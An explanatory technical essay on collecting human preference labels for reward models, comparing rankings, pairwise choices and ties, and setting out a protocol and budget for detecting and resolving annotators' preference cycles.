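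*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used rankings to train InstructGPT, an early model that followed users' instructions. A labeler first rated each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made things up. The labeler then ranked all the outputs for that prompt, usually between four and nine. OpenAI encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality but dropped the tied pairs before training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already used comparisons among four outputs, shown in random order.

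Ranking five responses produces ten pairwise labels, but these contain less information than ten separate judgments. Five responses have 120 possible orders, and about seven yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one. Errors in the labels are also correlated, since an annotator who ranks the best response last gets four pairs wrong. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they grouped all the pairs from each prompt into one training example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that without reweighting, prompts with more responses would dominate training. A prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four.

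Developers can also train on the whole ranking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Plackett–Luce model, the standard extension of Bradley–Terry, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left:

P(A, then B, then C) = e^sA/(e^sA + e^sB + e^sC) × e^sB/(e^sB + e^sC)

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking the responses in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%. Each response still has a single score, so the model can't represent a cycle.

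Pairs are now the more common format, and projects that show more responses don't always ask for a full ranking. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 people in five countries chose the best of four responses. Each choice places one response above the other three but doesn't order those three, so, like a full ranking, it can't contain a cycle.

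In *Assessing top-k preferences*, Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020) used separate grades to narrow a set of search results, then used comparisons to find and order the best five. The comparisons were useful because grades often couldn't separate the best answers. For a question about foods high in iron, 55 passages had received the top grade, but of the three the paper shows side by side, only one gives a comprehensive list. A labeling project could likewise rate all its responses and compare only the best few, although cycles are most likely among responses so close in quality.

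### Whether a ranking resolves the conflict

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues that ranking five responses is faster than labeling all ten pairs. This is plausible because each response appears in four of the ten pairs, while an annotator who ranks may need to read it only once. InstructGPT's outputs had a limit of 1,000 tokens, roughly 750 words. Long reports are harder to rank this way, because reading five of them at five minutes each takes 25 minutes, and by the end the annotator may remember little of the first.

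An annotator in that position will probably sort the reports one at a time instead of comparing every pair. Suppose the annotator who cycled on the heat-pump answers in the first section starts with A and B and puts A first. The annotator then compares C with B, the lower of the two, prefers B, and puts C last. The ranking is A, B, C, but the annotator never compared C with A and would have preferred C. Starting with B and C gives B, C, A, and starting with C and A gives C, A, B. The ranking hides the conflict and depends on the reading order, just as the fitted scores depended on which pair was missing.

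Ranking resolves some cycles. In the example about cost estimates, the annotator noticed B's error only when A's source was on screen. With all three answers in view, the annotator can use that source to check both B and C, and the order becomes C, A, B. Ranking also helps when an annotator's criteria change between sessions, because annotators usually complete a ranking in one sitting.

Ranking several responses together can't settle a trade-off that the guidelines leave contradictory. For InstructGPT's final evaluations, OpenAI told labelers that truthfulness and harmlessness usually matter more than helpfulness, but that outside high-stakes topics they should prefer an output that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful. Suppose B is much more helpful than A but slightly less truthful, and C is much more helpful than B but slightly less truthful. Under these instructions,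 B beats A and C beats B. If the two small losses of truthfulness add up to a large one, A also beats C. Anyone who ranks these outputs has to break the instructions for at least one pair, and the ranking doesn't show which.

People may also weigh things differently when they rank than when they compare pairs. Butler and Pogrebna's students ranked one gamble first far more often than they chose it over its closest rival. A project can test for this by having annotators judge some of the ranked responses in pairs on another day. If the pairwise judgments contradict the rankings more often than repeated judgments of the same pair contradict each other, the ranking format is changing the judgments.

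### Letting annotators declare a tie

A forced choice between nearly equal responses can create a cycle by accident. Allowing ties may prevent this, but ties are transitive only if they mean exactly equal quality. Annotators who choose "about the same" usually mean that they can't see a clear difference, and small differences add up. Suppose an annotator declares a tie whenever two responses differ by less than 1 point in overall quality. Responses worth 7.0, 6.4 and 5.8 then produce two ties between neighbors, but the annotator prefers the first to the third. These judgments don't form a cycle, and the three scores and the threshold explain them completely.

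For *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2017) took 12 search queries with 12 web pages each and paid crowd workers to judge every pair, once with a tie option and once without. At least three workers judged each pair, and a majority vote, weighted by the workers' accuracy where necessary, decided the label.

| Labels on three pages | Number of triples | Transitive |
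|---|---|---|
| No tie option | 2,640 | 96% |
| Tie option, all triples | 2,640 | 75% |
| Tie option, no ties in the triple | 566 | 98% |
| Tie option, one tie | 1,296 | 90% |
| Tie option, two or three ties | 778 | 32% |

The 32% transitivity rate reflects how Hui and Berberich define transitivity. They count a triple with two ties as transitive only if the third pair is also tied, so the rate means only that about a third of the 778 triples with at least two ties had three. Triples with exactly two ties account for 530 of the 668 failures in the tie format. All 530 could come from annotators who call a tie whenever the difference between two responses falls below a threshold, without judging inconsistently.

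The other 138 failures are real contradictions, such as A beating C, C beating B, and A tying with B. They make up 5% of triples, compared with 4% for cycles in the format without ties. Allowing ties reduced full cycles from 97 to 11, but mostly replaced them with contradictions that include a tie.

Chance, which Amidei suggests as a possible explanation for the gap between the two formats, explains only part of it. Someone who picks at random is transitive 75% of the time with two options but only 48% with three. A gap remains after adjusting for this. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect transitivity is 1, Hui and Berberich's results are 0.84 without ties and 0.52 with them.

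These results are not evidence about cycles in individual workers' judgments. Each worker judged a small part of the data and seldom saw all three pairs in a triple, so a failure of transitivity may mean only that different workers decided different pairs. Workers clearly had different thresholds for declaring a tie. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.50 without the tie option and 0.25 with it. When Hui and Berberich looked only at whether workers had declared a tie, agreement was 0.07. If guidelines offer a tie, they should define it, for example as two responses that would serve the user equally well.

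Leaving out the tie option has a cost too. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that it distorts how strongly the reward model thinks people prefer one response. A version of the Bradley–Terry model with ties shows why:

P(A beats B) = e^sA/(e^sA + θe^sB)

The larger θ is, the more often annotators declare a tie. Suppose they pick A 50% of the time, pick B 10% of the time and declare a tie 40% of the time. These rates fit a θ of 3 and a lead for A of 1.10 points. If ties aren't allowed and annotators flip a coin whenever they would have declared one, A wins 70% of the time, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model estimates the lead at only 0.85 points.

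The paper assumes that annotators break ties by coin flip. An annotator who instead always breaks ties by picking the clearer response is following a lexicographic semiorder, which can produce the same cycle every time.

### Small changes to the task

Asking annotators which attribute decided their choice takes a few seconds. For the heat-pump answers, the record would list accuracy, completeness and clarity, which explains the cycle. Free-text explanations are harder to sort, but they let annotators give reasons that aren't on the list. In Community Alignment, annotators explained 44% of their choices, and reviewers checked samples of the explanations. But there is little reason to expect explanations to prevent cycles, since Kivetz and Simonson's museum visitors explained their choices and still treated missing values inconsistently.

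A fixed order of criteria prevents cycles only if annotators apply it strictly, which OpenAI's labelers didn't have to do. Applying the order to defined score levels, as in the previous section, avoids cycles.

The position of the responses on the screen can affect the cycle rate. Suppose a careless annotator always picks the response on the left. If the project shows A left of B, B left of C, and A left of C, the verdicts are perfectly transitive. If it randomizes the positions, the same annotator's verdicts form cycles in a quarter of triads. A low cycle rate is therefore weak evidence of careful judgment unless positions were random. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) has each judge compare every pair in both orders. This would double the reading for long responses, so it makes more sense to swap positions only on pairs that the project repeats anyway.

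When a cycle appears, the project could show the annotator all three responses together. This should help if the annotator overlooked something in one pair. It may not help with a difficult trade-off, and in Kivetz and Simonson's experiment, majority choices still formed cycles after people had seen all three products. Nobody appears to have tested this with long responses, or measured whether annotators produce fewer cycles when they state the deciding attribute. A project that tries either method should keep the original verdicts and leave half of the annotators on the old format for comparison.

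### A protocol for checking

Most datasets can't reveal one person's cycles, so a project has to collect triads on purpose. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that testing every label would cost too much, but argue that even a small set of repeated items is informative. A check for cycles could work like this:

1. Choose prompts with three responses each. Most triads should contain responses of similar quality with different strengths, and some should have a clear winner. A language model can supply the variety if the project asks it for deliberately different answers, as the creators of Community Alignment did.
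2. Give all three pairs to the same annotator in one session, with random positions and other work in between. This makes earlier verdicts harder to remember without leaving much time for criteria to change.
3. Repeat some of the pairs later with the positions swapped.
4. Count cycles separately for close triads and for triads with a clear winner. Cycles in the second group suggest slips or carelessness.
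5. Compare the cycle rate with the rate that slips alone would produce.
6. Run every cyclic triad again after a week or two.

For the comparison in step 5, the simplest prediction is half the disagreement rate on repeated pairs, as in the earlier estimate for SciArena. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged 75 pairs of AI responses again after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Disagreement of 32% predicts cycles in 16% of triads, so a project with similar annotators could see that many without anyone having cyclic preferences. (The true prediction may be lower, because some people may have switched to "about the same".)

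Half the disagreement rate can be misleading if slips are uneven. In this table, the annotator's ranking is A, B, C unless the first column says otherwise:

| How often the annotator slips | Disagreement on repeated pairs | Predicted cycles | Actual cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every pair | 18% | 9% | 9% |
| 20% on neighbors, 4% on A and C | 24% | 12% | 6% |
| 10% on neighbors, 30% on A and C | 26% | 13% | 25% |
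| 10% on every pair, but one triad in ten has a true cycle | 18% | 9% | 15% |

The second row is probably the most typical, since people should find the best and worst responses easiest to tell apart. In that case, the simple prediction is too high and could hide some true cycles. The third row would look like strong evidence of cyclic preferences even though there are none. Repeating all three pairs in some triads shows whether slips are more common on some pairs than others. The models described earlier can use those data for a formal test.

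Having the annotator judge the cyclic triads again takes less work and helps distinguish true cycles from slips. If each judgment has a 10% chance of being a slip, a true cycle that appears once will reappear in the same direction 73% of the time, compared with 7% for a cycle caused by slips.

### The budget

The number of triads depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a cycle rate p and a margin of error m, a 95% confidence interval requires about

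n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

To estimate a rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points, a project needs 3.84 × 0.09/0.0009, or 385 triads. These require 1,155 comparisons, which take between 190 and 290 hours at 10 to 15 minutes each. For a margin of 5 points, the project needs 139 triads, or 417 comparisons.

Repeating 200 pairs, in addition to the triad comparisons, would measure a disagreement rate of 18% to within about 5 percentage points, and therefore the predicted cycle rate to within about 3. If 10% of the 385 triads are cyclic, rerunning the cyclic ones adds about 116 comparisons. The whole check then takes around 1,470 comparisons, or 245 to 370 hours, not counting any triads with a clear winner.

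The formula is for independent triads, but triads from the same annotator tend to resemble each other. If each person judges 20 triads and the correlation between one person's triads is 0.05, the project needs 1.95 times as many triads (1 + 19 × 0.05). That raises the number to 751 triads from 38 people. Six comparisons among the same four responses produce four triads, but this saves less work than it seems to because each comparison belongs to two triads, so a single slip can create two cycles.

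This budget is an average for the project and can't be used to infer much about any one annotator, who might contribute 20 triads and two cycles. A few difficult prompts can also go unnoticed in an average, as Gupta and Kumar found with AI judges, so the project should check where cycles occur as well as how many there are.

### What to do with a cycle

The first step is to have the same annotator judge the three pairs again without mentioning the cycle. The annotator's reasons then help decide between four responses:

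| What the second round shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| The annotator misread something or missed an error | Relabel the pair |
| The verdicts change, and the annotator can't say why | Record a tie |
| The annotator applied a standard in one pair and not in another | Add a criterion and judge all three pairs again |
| The same cycle returns for reasons the annotator stands by | Keep it |

Relabeling works best when the annotator is given better ways to check. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports agreement of 81% on objective tasks for people working alone and 93% for people combined with language models and search tools. But correcting cycles leaves many slips in place. If an annotator slips on 10% of verdicts, 27% of triads contain at least one slip, but only 9% are cycles. The other 18% look consistent but have the wrong order.

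Recording ties instead of a complete cycle hardly changes the reward model's scores, because the cycle already pulls the three responses toward equal scores, but it does keep people from later mistaking three guesses for three firm preferences. If the responses suit different needs and the annotator can't rank them, "no clear order" is more accurate than a tie.

Adding a criterion, such as a requirement to check every cost estimate, may make older labels wrong even where no cycle appeared, so the project should record which guideline version each label followed. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar distinction for inconsistent ratings in general. They would exclude answers given without any real preference, repair the task where it caused the inconsistency, and keep genuine preferences as training data.

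A cycle that reappears when the annotator compares the responses again may still come from a flaw the annotator overlooks every time, so someone else should check the facts before the project keeps the cycle. The label should then record which attribute decided each pair, so that a developer who needs a single best answer can work out which attribute matters most to the user.
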